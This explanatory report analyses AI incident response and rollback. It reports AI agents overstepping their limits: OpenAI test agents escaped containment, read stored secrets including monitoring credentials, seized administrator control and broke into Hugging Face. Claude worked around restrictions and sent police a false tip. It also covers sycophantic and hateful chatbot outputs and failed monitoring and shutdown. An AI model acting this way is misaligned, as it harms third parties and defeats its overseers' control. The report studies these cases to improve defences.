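OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan when this happened. It acknowledges that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings contributed to the incident, and that this kind of agent behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its promised changes address most of the decisions that went wrong:

| Promised change | What it might have altered |
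|---|---|
| Severity levels that state which agent behaviour staff must escalate | The team's observation in May would have reached the people in charge |
| For the most severe alerts, a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The test might have stopped on 27 June |
| Clear rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | Somebody would have had to justify the restart on 7 July |
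| A tool that halts all tests of one kind at once | Staff could have stopped the agents faster on 19 July |

The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable of these changes because under it the staff would have needed a reason to continue the 27 June test, rather than a reason to stop it.

OpenAI's timeline for 19 July gives a rough idea of how much the rule could matter. The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, about five in the morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, and they later gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the rule gives them another 30 to decide. If OpenAI had classed the alarm as severe and staff had followed the rule, the tests would have stopped at about 13:03, about 100 minutes before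 the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring will catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this one. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, did not prevent it.

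OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had judged that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level. A written threshold may have caused a costly pause, which is a point in favour of safety frameworks. But the Hugging Face incident happened just before the pause, so OpenAI might have paused even without the framework.

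### The September escape

On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced its security improvements on 18 August. Kahn concludes that the improvements were insufficient, and OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls.

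The response had become faster, however:

| Alarm | Time until OpenAI stopped the agents |
|---|---|
| 27 June | About eight days, after an outage |
| 19 July | About five and a half hours until it began stopping the tests |
| 20 September | About two and a half hours |

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in the September response, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it.

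The agent was therefore loose for up to 168 minutes, and a human had already acknowledged the alarm for 150 of them. Instant detection would have saved only about a tenth of that time. It isn't clear why nobody stopped the run by hand sooner, but the engineer may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If the alert was in the most severe class, the staff also broke the new 30-minute rule within weeks of its announcement. A line in the plan telling the engineer to check that the agent has stopped would be easy to add.

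OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tried again to break the system. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

This suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. In June it let a test continue although agents were using a shared service to reach other systems, and in September it halted its most important work after an agent consulted a chatbot. But by September it was also under much more pressure. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and lawmakers were already demanding a slowdown. Its response to a small incident that no outsider knows about would be a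 better test of its willingness to stop.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's alarm, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page with a tip form, it claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched the killer's description, although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

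The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". OpenAI has been similarly slow. One of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September.

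No response plan could have helped in Philadelphia before somebody noticed the tip. Anthropic had prepared by giving the model written rules. According to Bot Mutiny, these barred it from buying anything, opening or using accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. A list of forbidden actions, like a plan for a particular emergency, fails when something happens that its writers didn't foresee. Software that let the agent read pages but not send anything would have blocked the tip even if nobody had thought of police tip forms.

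Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in a report on several unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company notified the government agencies involved, began changing its training, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will restore access after confirming that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

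Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually removed an ability from their agents and set a condition for restoring it, which OpenAI had failed to do on 7 July. However, "reliably" needs a numerical threshold. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of such actions, Anthropic would have to plant about 300 realistic examples, and the monitor would have to catch them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%).

### Would a better plan have helped?

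OpenAI's own account supports the view that better planning would have helped. At each of the three early warnings, a sentence or two in the response plan could have changed what people did. Writing those sentences would have taken very little time and effort compared with the investigation, the rebuilt systems and the delayed training that followed.

The other view is that OpenAI had a plan, an alarm and staff who could see that something was wrong, but lacked good detection and the will to stop. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. A company that wants to keep going can also class almost any alert as minor, regardless of its plan.

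Poor detection explains the false police tip well, but it explains what happened at OpenAI over the summer less well. By 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had seized administrator control of an internal service. Better monitoring would have shown them more, but they already knew enough to justify stopping.

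Willingness to act is harder to separate from planning, because a plan can make people more willing. With a written threshold, an engineer who stops an expensive test over a false alarm can say that the rule required it. A threshold would probably have made a difference on 27 June, when on-call staff had to decide. It is less clear that one would have prevented the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI had strong evidence of a serious problem and believed it had fixed the problem.

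Prevention might have achieved more than any of these responses. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or letting agents give up on them, might have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It can't add those safeguards to every test, because some tests measure what a model can do without them.

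### Are agents too fast for a human plan?

The argument from speed is that a plan that depends on people is useless, because AI agents can do serious damage before anyone reads the alarm. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board between 7 and 13 July, an average of about seven a minute. No committee could keep up with that rate, let alone approve a response to each step.

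In these incidents, though, the agents were fairly slow overall, even though they took each action quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days and followed six weeks of warnings, so a person with a phone and the right authority had plenty of time to prevent it. The events of 19 July moved faster, but an engineer still had more than two and a half hours between the alarm and the theft of the secrets. More capable agents may leave much less time. OpenAI accepts this, writing that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

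The usual reply is that software can stop the agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

Automatic shutdown is a good response when the software detects the dangerous action and the shutdown works. Anthropic's classifier would probably not have caught the false tip, because the model involved was allowed to use the internet and wasn't escaping from anything. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so developers need to keep the shutdown system out of the agents' reach.

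Automatic shutdown still needs a person to check that it worked. Suppose it stops the agents within a minute 90% of the time. If nobody checks and the agents run for 150 minutes whenever it fails, they run for about 16 minutes on average. If an engineer checks after ten minutes and stops them by hand, the average falls below two minutes. The engineer no longer has to react within seconds and can follow a written plan for slower tasks, such as confirming the shutdown, saving the records, calling the victim and deciding when to restart.

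### Hindsight and small numbers

The alert of 27 June is easier to recognize as a warning now that we know what happened in July. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed. If only one in 500 led to anything serious, letting the test continue may have been reasonable, despite the outcome. OpenAI's two accounts differ on this point. OpenAI writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should have".

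A fairer way to judge the decision would be to give engineers at other companies only the facts available on 27 June, mixed with harmless alerts, and count how many would have stopped the test. Giving half of the engineers a written threshold would also show whether the threshold helps.

Almost everything known about OpenAI's early decisions comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their independent review therefore didn't cover the warnings in May and June, the repairs on 5 July or the response on 19 July. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be credible, but outsiders can't check what it left out.

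The best-documented incidents are probably not typical. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of others, and an agent that someone stopped within a minute is unlikely to make the news. If developers published when they noticed each incident, who had the authority to stop it and how long it took to stop, researchers could learn much more than they can from a few well-known incidents.

By OpenAI's dates, all four alarms described here (27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September) went off on a Saturday or Sunday. If alarms were equally likely on every day of the week, the chance of this would be less than 1%. The pattern may still mean nothing, because anyone who searches four events for something in common will usually find it. Thin weekend staffing could explain the slow responses, and OpenAI could check by comparing how quickly its staff respond to alarms at weekends and on weekdays.

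## How quickly can a developer withdraw or roll back a model?

In 2025 OpenAI needed about a day to replace a faulty model with an earlier version. A developer can change a model's instructions or switch it off much faster. But companies have often taken longer to notice a fault than to fix it, and a rollback can't undo harm that has already happened.

### How a rollback works

For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, a rollback goes roughly like this:

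1. Before each release, the developer saves the current model together with the instructions, filters and tools that run with it.
2. If the new version misbehaves, engineers load the saved one onto enough computers to serve everybody. This is quick if the old version is still running beside the new one, and slower if the developer has given its computers other work.
3. The engineers change the routing, the rules that decide which version answers each request. They may move a small share of requests first, in case the old version no longer works with the rest of the system.
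4. They move the remaining requests and check that none still reach the faulty version.

The last check matters because routing can fail without anyone noticing. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests to Claude went to the wrong servers in August and early September 2025. This was one of three faults that made the model's answers worse, and Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice them. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had fixes for all three in place by 12 September.

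In a gradual release, the developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems, and then increases the share. The old version keeps running during the release, so rolling back requires little more than routing users back to it.

Engineers can also change the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This can take only minutes because the model itself stays the same. It is a weaker remedy, since the model may not follow the new instructions consistently.

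### Measures short of a rollback

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, listed the ways a developer can restrict a model after release. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, groups them into five kinds:

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block a suspicious account, or serve only approved customers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
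| Limits on abilities | Filter out dangerous answers; stop the model from setting itself new tasks |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; remove tools such as a web browser |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its computers, or delete it |

A developer can combine these measures to suit the problem. A filter may be enough if the model is giving out designs for dangerous viruses, while a cap on requests slows a campaign that depends on volume. In the report, rollback is mainly a fallback for customers who can't manage without a model when the newest one is unavailable.

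O'Brien and colleagues also recommend preparing the decision in advance, by setting thresholds for action and naming who may act. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. The head of the security team consults a written playbook and shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. The case shows that a playbook would have to let staff shut a model down without waiting for the chief executive, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence that playbooks work.

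The list of measures has hardly changed since 2023. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, repeats the list and adds that developers need continuous logging to support these measures. A 2024 Tech Policy Press article found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked clear, detailed plans for responding to incidents after release. Later additions include the short-term containment plans that Brennen recommends and the federal practices of October 2026. The federal practices deal with agents inside the developer's own network, where there may be no customers whose access could be restricted.

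### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives most of this timeline:

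| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | They began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI restored the earlier version of ChatGPT's model for free users first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 29 April that paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

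The rollback therefore took about a quarter of the four days between the end of the release and the return of the old model. OpenAI could probably have gone faster, but it says it took the time to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The prompt change was a sensible way to reduce the harm while the slower work went on.

OpenAI had a chance to avoid the incident before the release, when some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI now says the decision was wrong, and has promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test results are good.

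Users' approval contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had started to train the model partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. In the imagined case of the hijacked requests, an automatic limit cuts off most users once more than 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. A similar limit would probably have missed the flattering model, since many users were happy with it.

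OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff followed a written rollback plan. The case shows the value of preparing a stored model and a way to return to it, but it provides little evidence about whether a written plan helps.

### Grok in July 2025

Ten weeks later, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model accidentally restored old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

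The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok, at about 3 pm the next day. Staff had noticed bad responses that morning, so the bot went on posting for roughly three hours or more while they investigated. They found the harmful lines by removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed, which they could have done after turning the bot off. The first bad posts may have looked like isolated mistakes, but pausing a chatbot's replies on a social network for an hour does little harm.

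Restoring an earlier Grok model would probably not have helped, because xAI attributed the fault to the bot's instructions. Stopping the bot also didn't remove its existing posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI was deleting posts and had acted to stop Grok from publishing hate speech.

### Faults that take weeks to notice

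A fault that is harder to recognise than praise for Hitler can last for weeks, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort because some users were waiting too long for answers. It reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days later, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A software bug introduced on 26 March lasted 15 days, and a system prompt change meant to shorten answers lasted four days.

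Changing a default setting back should be quick, so Anthropic must have spent nearly all of the 34 days noticing the problem and deciding what to do. It began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The faults also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

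These faults affected quality rather than safety. But a model that had become slightly worse at handling a suicidal user, or slightly more willing to help a criminal, might resemble Claude Code in March much more than Grok in July.

### Which delay is worth cutting?

If a model does harm at a steady rate, the total depends on how long three steps take:

harm = harm per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to roll back)

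Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new version of a model has 10,000 harmful conversations a day. If the developer takes three days to detect the problem, one to decide what to do and one to roll the model back, there will be 50,000 harmful conversations.

| Improvement | Harmful conversations | Number avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | |
| Rollback takes an hour instead of a day | About 40,400 | About 9,600 |
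| Detection takes one day instead of three | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| The engineer on duty changes the system prompt on detection, which prevents 80% of the harm until the rollback is complete | 34,000 | 16,000 |

Even an instant rollback could avoid only 10,000 of these conversations, because it can't shorten the other steps. Letting an engineer apply a partial remedy at once helps more, and it requires little except authority and a tested prompt. But a developer that noticed the fault within an hour and needed three days to restore the old model should work on the rollback first.

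Releasing the new version to only 5% of users would cut the harm to 500 conversations a day, but it might also delay detection. If staff notice a fault only after a certain number of complaints, detection would take 20 times as long, and the same 30,000 harmful conversations would happen first. The two days of deciding and rolling back would then add 1,000 conversations instead of 20,000. A small release works best when somebody is actively looking for problems. If reviewers read a sample of conversations closely and still find the fault in three days, the total would fall to 2,500 harmful conversations.

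### How Knight Capital made its losses worse

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software began placing unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

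In the days before Knight Capital's trading failure, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Certain orders carried a flag that turned on the new feature on the seven updated servers but turned on Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

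Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders were still arriving with the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg as well.

The engineers had restored the old software but not the old orders that went with it. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by restoring an earlier model but leaving it with new tools or instructions that nobody had tested it with. The developer should therefore save the model together with its tools and instructions before a release, and practise restoring them all.

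Disconnecting Knight's servers from the market would have been safer than a rollback, because it would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff during an incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. This is one of the better arguments for a written plan, since a one-sentence instruction could have saved many millions of dollars. But Knight also missed chances to prevent the incident. A second technician could have found the forgotten server by checking the installation. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

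Rehearsing a recovery also requires care. In October 2011, Knight held a weekend disaster test, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. A practice rollback, like any deliberate failure test, should end with a check that everything is back to normal.

### Why CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal wasn't enough

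CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that made Windows machines crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Even so, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

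The withdrawal protected computers that connected later. Many that had already crashed could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, so CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a manual workaround. The company introduced automated repairs on 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online by 24 July, and about 99%, a normal level, by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they make the repair look faster than it was.

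A gradual release would have helped far more than a faster withdrawal. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but it did not do this for the kind of update that failed. If it had sent the update to 1% of the machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have needed repair instead of 8.5 million. Crashes are obvious, so a small release would not have delayed detection much. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for these updates and promised to test rollbacks.

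Most leading AI models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, which makes withdrawal easier. The developer can route all new requests to the previous version without having to repair customers' computers. CrowdStrike's position is closer to that of a developer whose model runs on other people's machines.

### Models that others have downloaded

A rollback, like a kill switch, can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can stop offering the file, publish a warning and release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to switch, and a criminal who prefers the faulty version will keep it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. Developers can't roll back stolen copies of a model either.

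One suggested remedy is for cloud companies to detect dangerous models and shut them down, since most large deployments run in their data centres. This would make it harder to run such a model for thousands of users, but it would not affect copies on private computers.

### Actions that an agent has already taken

Rolling back a model changes its future behavior but doesn't undo what it has already done, such as making a payment, sending an email or showing its operators a password. If the developer replaced its agents' model with an older one at two in the morning, the other company would still have to find out what the agents had read and changed on its server, and replace any credentials they had taken. Any program the agents had left running there might also keep running.

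Developers can limit this damage by making an agent's actions reversible in advance. For example, they could hold outgoing payments for an hour, or have the agent edit a copy of a database instead of the original. A plan can then specify what the engineer should cancel first. Neither approach helps with leaked information, because nobody can take it back.

### Customers and users who object

Companies build products around a particular version of a model, and an older version may handle their instructions differently or be unable to do the task. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow emergency restrictions and exempt them from uptime guarantees. They also want customers in dangerous fields to have a fallback ready, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Fallbacks also reduce the disruption when a model is restricted over a false alarm.

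The report notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, in both cases before many other products depended on them. It warns that companies may be less willing to withdraw a model that other services rely on heavily. Gekker and colleagues call for response playbooks for AI supply chains, in which users often reach a model through another company's product.

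Some users become personally attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost something like a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying users within days. OpenAI was launching a new product, not responding to an incident, so it might have refused to restore the model if safety had been at stake. But when a model flatters people or encourages their delusions, the users it harms most may also be the most attached to it. A developer should expect them to protest and prepare an explanation, and perhaps extra support, before it withdraws such a model.

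### When no earlier version is safe

Rolling back helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. A tendency to deceive, for instance, might have been present in several generations of a model before anyone found it. In the hijacked requests scenario, the developer withdraws its model and refuses to restore any earlier one until it has tested them all for the same behaviour. Old versions can also lack protections that the developer added later, and in Grok's case the old instructions were the problem.

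The developer needs a test for the fault before it can choose a replacement model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but it had seen how the earlier version of GPT-4o behaved in public use. A developer that discovered a rare and dangerous behaviour could not rely on experience in the same way, because the earlier version might have behaved just as badly without anyone noticing.

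Rollback matters even less in a control incident inside the developer's own network. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so OpenAI had no service to restore and only needed to stop the agents.

If every available version of the model is unsafe, customers have to fall back on ordinary software or on people. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages could test this fallback by switching the model off for one quiet afternoon, with extra staff on hand, and measuring how long patients wait for an answer.

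## Could rival AI developers act together in an emergency?

Rival AI developers can already warn each other about dangerous flaws and attacks, but they have no known agreement on what each would do after a warning. Earlier emergencies show that competitors can organise a joint response within weeks if their staff know each other and each company controls something the others need. Keeping a joint response going for years has been harder.

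### Emergencies that one company can't handle

A developer can switch off its own model without anybody's help. Other emergencies need several companies:

| Emergency | Why one company isn't enough | What others would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that defeats the safeguards of several models | Fixing one model leaves the rest exposed | Fix their own models before the details become public |
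| Stolen model weights | The thief can run the model on computers the developer doesn't control | Cloud companies look for the model and shut it down |
| Agents active on another company's systems | The developer can stop its agents, but only the victim can search and repair its own systems | Compare records and replace stolen passwords |
| A criminal campaign that moves between AI providers | Each provider sees only part of it | Tell each other what to look for |

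A warning could be especially valuable when criminals use one provider's model until it blocks them, then move to the next. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of six providers takes five days to notice the criminals, giving them 30 days of access. If the first provider's warning lets the other five block them on arrival, they have only five days. However, the criminals could also switch to an open-weight model that they run themselves.

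### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The main channel between the leading developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In May 2026 the Forum published a brief that distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of knowledge about risks, mostly before anything has gone wrong. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust.

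The Forum focuses on sharing information and, according to its slides for a NIST workshop, takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its brief leaves the response mainly to the affected developer. The outside helpers listed in the brief include lawyers, forensic experts and government agencies, but not rival developers.

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to add procedures for a particular threat to their own response plans.

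This should help most with flaws that several companies' models share and with campaigns that move from one company to another. It could also help with stolen weights, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud services. But each company that receives a warning still decides for itself whether to act. The Forum calls its first-year results promising and reports concrete safety improvements at member companies, but the brief contains no figures, and outsiders can't tell how quickly a warning reaches the other members.

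The Forum also argues that companies will share less information if sharing it triggers a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in making this argument, since accepting it would limit what regulators learn. The argument is still plausible, because health agencies have withheld exercise results for fear of criticism.

### Does joint preparation get too little money?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies will spend too little on preparing to act together. The economic reasoning is roughly this:

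1. A company that prepares for a joint response pays for the staff and standby equipment itself, and may have to slow its own development.
2. Much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public.
3. Each company therefore spends less than would be best for everyone, and hopes that others will do the work.
4. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because a published promise gives them less freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors.

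An agreement between companies could solve this if each would save more from all the teams combined than it spends on its own. Suppose, hypothetically, that a standby team costs a developer $5 million a year and prevents $2 million of damage at each of six developers, including the one that pays for it, plus $20 million of damage to the public. No developer would pay $5 million to save itself $2 million. But if all six had a team, each would pay $5 million and save $12 million, so they should all be willing to sign an agreement.

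If each team prevented only $500,000 of damage at each developer, even an agreement among all the developers would save each developer $3 million. The public benefit would still make the teams well worth having, but a government would have to fund or require them.

Mengesha's evidence for a gap comes mainly from reviewing policies and proposals, most of which deal with prevention. This doesn't prove that companies are leaving emergency preparation to each other. Prevention may be a better use of the money, as Mengesha accepts it often is, or companies may not have got round to a new problem. The Forum's agreement fits the economic explanation fairly well, since members share information, which requires little of them, but have announced no joint standby team. However, each company may have more to lose from an accident at a rival than this explanation implies, because the accident could bring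 new laws or public anger on the whole industry.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. It might find, for example, that a developer expects a cloud company to shut down a stolen model within an hour, while the cloud company intends to wait for a court order.

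Comparing plans would take little effort and could expose such contradictions early, but it wouldn't change who bears the burden of acting. Mengesha suggests rewards for good plans, such as easier access to government contracts, and bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised. Someone would then have to judge, perhaps during a crisis, whether the conditions for acting had been met.

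Mengesha also acknowledges that companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, the kind of plans Clarke calls fantasy documents. The smallest useful version of the registry therefore includes regular tabletop exercises. These would not show whether a cloud company can find a stolen model, so the participants would also need to test that by searching for a harmless one.

### How competitors contained the Conficker worm

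In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began spreading through a flaw in Windows, eventually infecting millions of computers. Every day, early versions generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them. By registering one of those addresses, the worm's author could send the infected machines an update or a command to attack.

Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its lists of addresses, so defenders could register the addresses first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the operators of domains such as .com worked together to do this.

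The group's members had no prior agreement. Many of the core members already knew each other from earlier work against malware, and others could be introduced by a mutual contact. An internet security conference in Atlanta in early February 2009, arranged before anyone knew the group would need it, brought many of them together. Georgia Tech stored the data so that no competitor controlled it.

The group was able to block the addresses because, besides the friendships among its members, it included the companies that controlled several of the largest domains. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, also waived its registration fees, which it had never been asked to do before.

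The author responded with a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day across 116 top-level domains. The group had less than three weeks to reach the domain operators in more than 100 countries, and most of them cooperated.

All but one of the 15 members interviewed for the report thought the group had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the author planned such an attack. The record of blocked addresses is better evidence. The group had to block at least 250 addresses a day in March, or 7,750 in total. It missed two, which allowed more machines to upgrade to the new version. Joint defence can be demanding because one participant's mistake may be enough for an attacker to succeed.

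The group failed to clean the infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million were still infected six years after the blocking began. A few organisations could block the addresses, but millions of owners had to act to clean the computers. Some national domain operators also stopped blocking addresses for the later version, and some complained of the time and money it took, which supports Mengesha's argument about costs.

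A few companies control access to the leading commercial models, so stopping a misuse campaign on them would resemble the blocking. Removing a dangerous open-weight model from private computers would resemble the clean-up.

Relying on acquaintances also had limits in this case. One researcher who joined more than a month late said "nobody invited us". The group later recommended an official way to alert the US government, since members had been contacting agencies separately through people they knew.

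### How power companies share repair crews

US electricity companies have arranged their cooperation in advance. According to the Edison Electric Institute, the industry's association, a company can borrow repair workers and equipment from others after a severe storm under voluntary agreements, most of them managed by six regional groups.

After Hurricane Katrina and Superstorm Sandy, electric utilities needed more help than their regional mutual assistance groups could provide, according to Electric Perspectives' *Maintaining a Flexible and Effective Mutual Assistance System*. Utilities reviewed the system in 2013. A presentation by the Edison Electric Institute (2014) describes a "National Response Event", which the industry can declare when an outage requires crews from several regional groups. Companies first honour their existing commitments. AI developers have no equivalent rule for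 deciding when to treat an incident at one company as an emergency for all of them.

Most of the benefit comes from the shared crews, while the agreements save companies from negotiating terms during a storm. Extra crews almost certainly restore power sooner, but most accounts of how well the system works come from the industry. For example, in *From Sandy to Today*, the association supports its crew-sharing software with praise from an executive at a member company. A better test would compare how quickly customers regained power in similar storms before and after the 2013 changes.

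Informal arrangements can still fail in practice. The National Academies warn that police and other responders may not know that utilities have arranged access for repair crews, which can cause serious delays. After a cyberattack, investigators might also treat damaged systems as evidence when crews need to repair them. An AI developer and the victim of an incident could face the same conflict if the police wanted to preserve a server that engineers needed to fix.

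AI developers are less likely than utilities to lend each other staff, for two reasons. They compete for the same customers, while most utilities serve separate areas and can lend a crew without helping a rival. Also, a flaw shared by several models could affect every developer at once, while a storm usually leaves distant utilities untouched. Suppose there are six developers with 20 trained responders each, and a serious incident requires 50 responders at each affected developer. If only one were affected, it could borrow six people from each of the others. If all six were affected, they would need 300 responders and have only 120.

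### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

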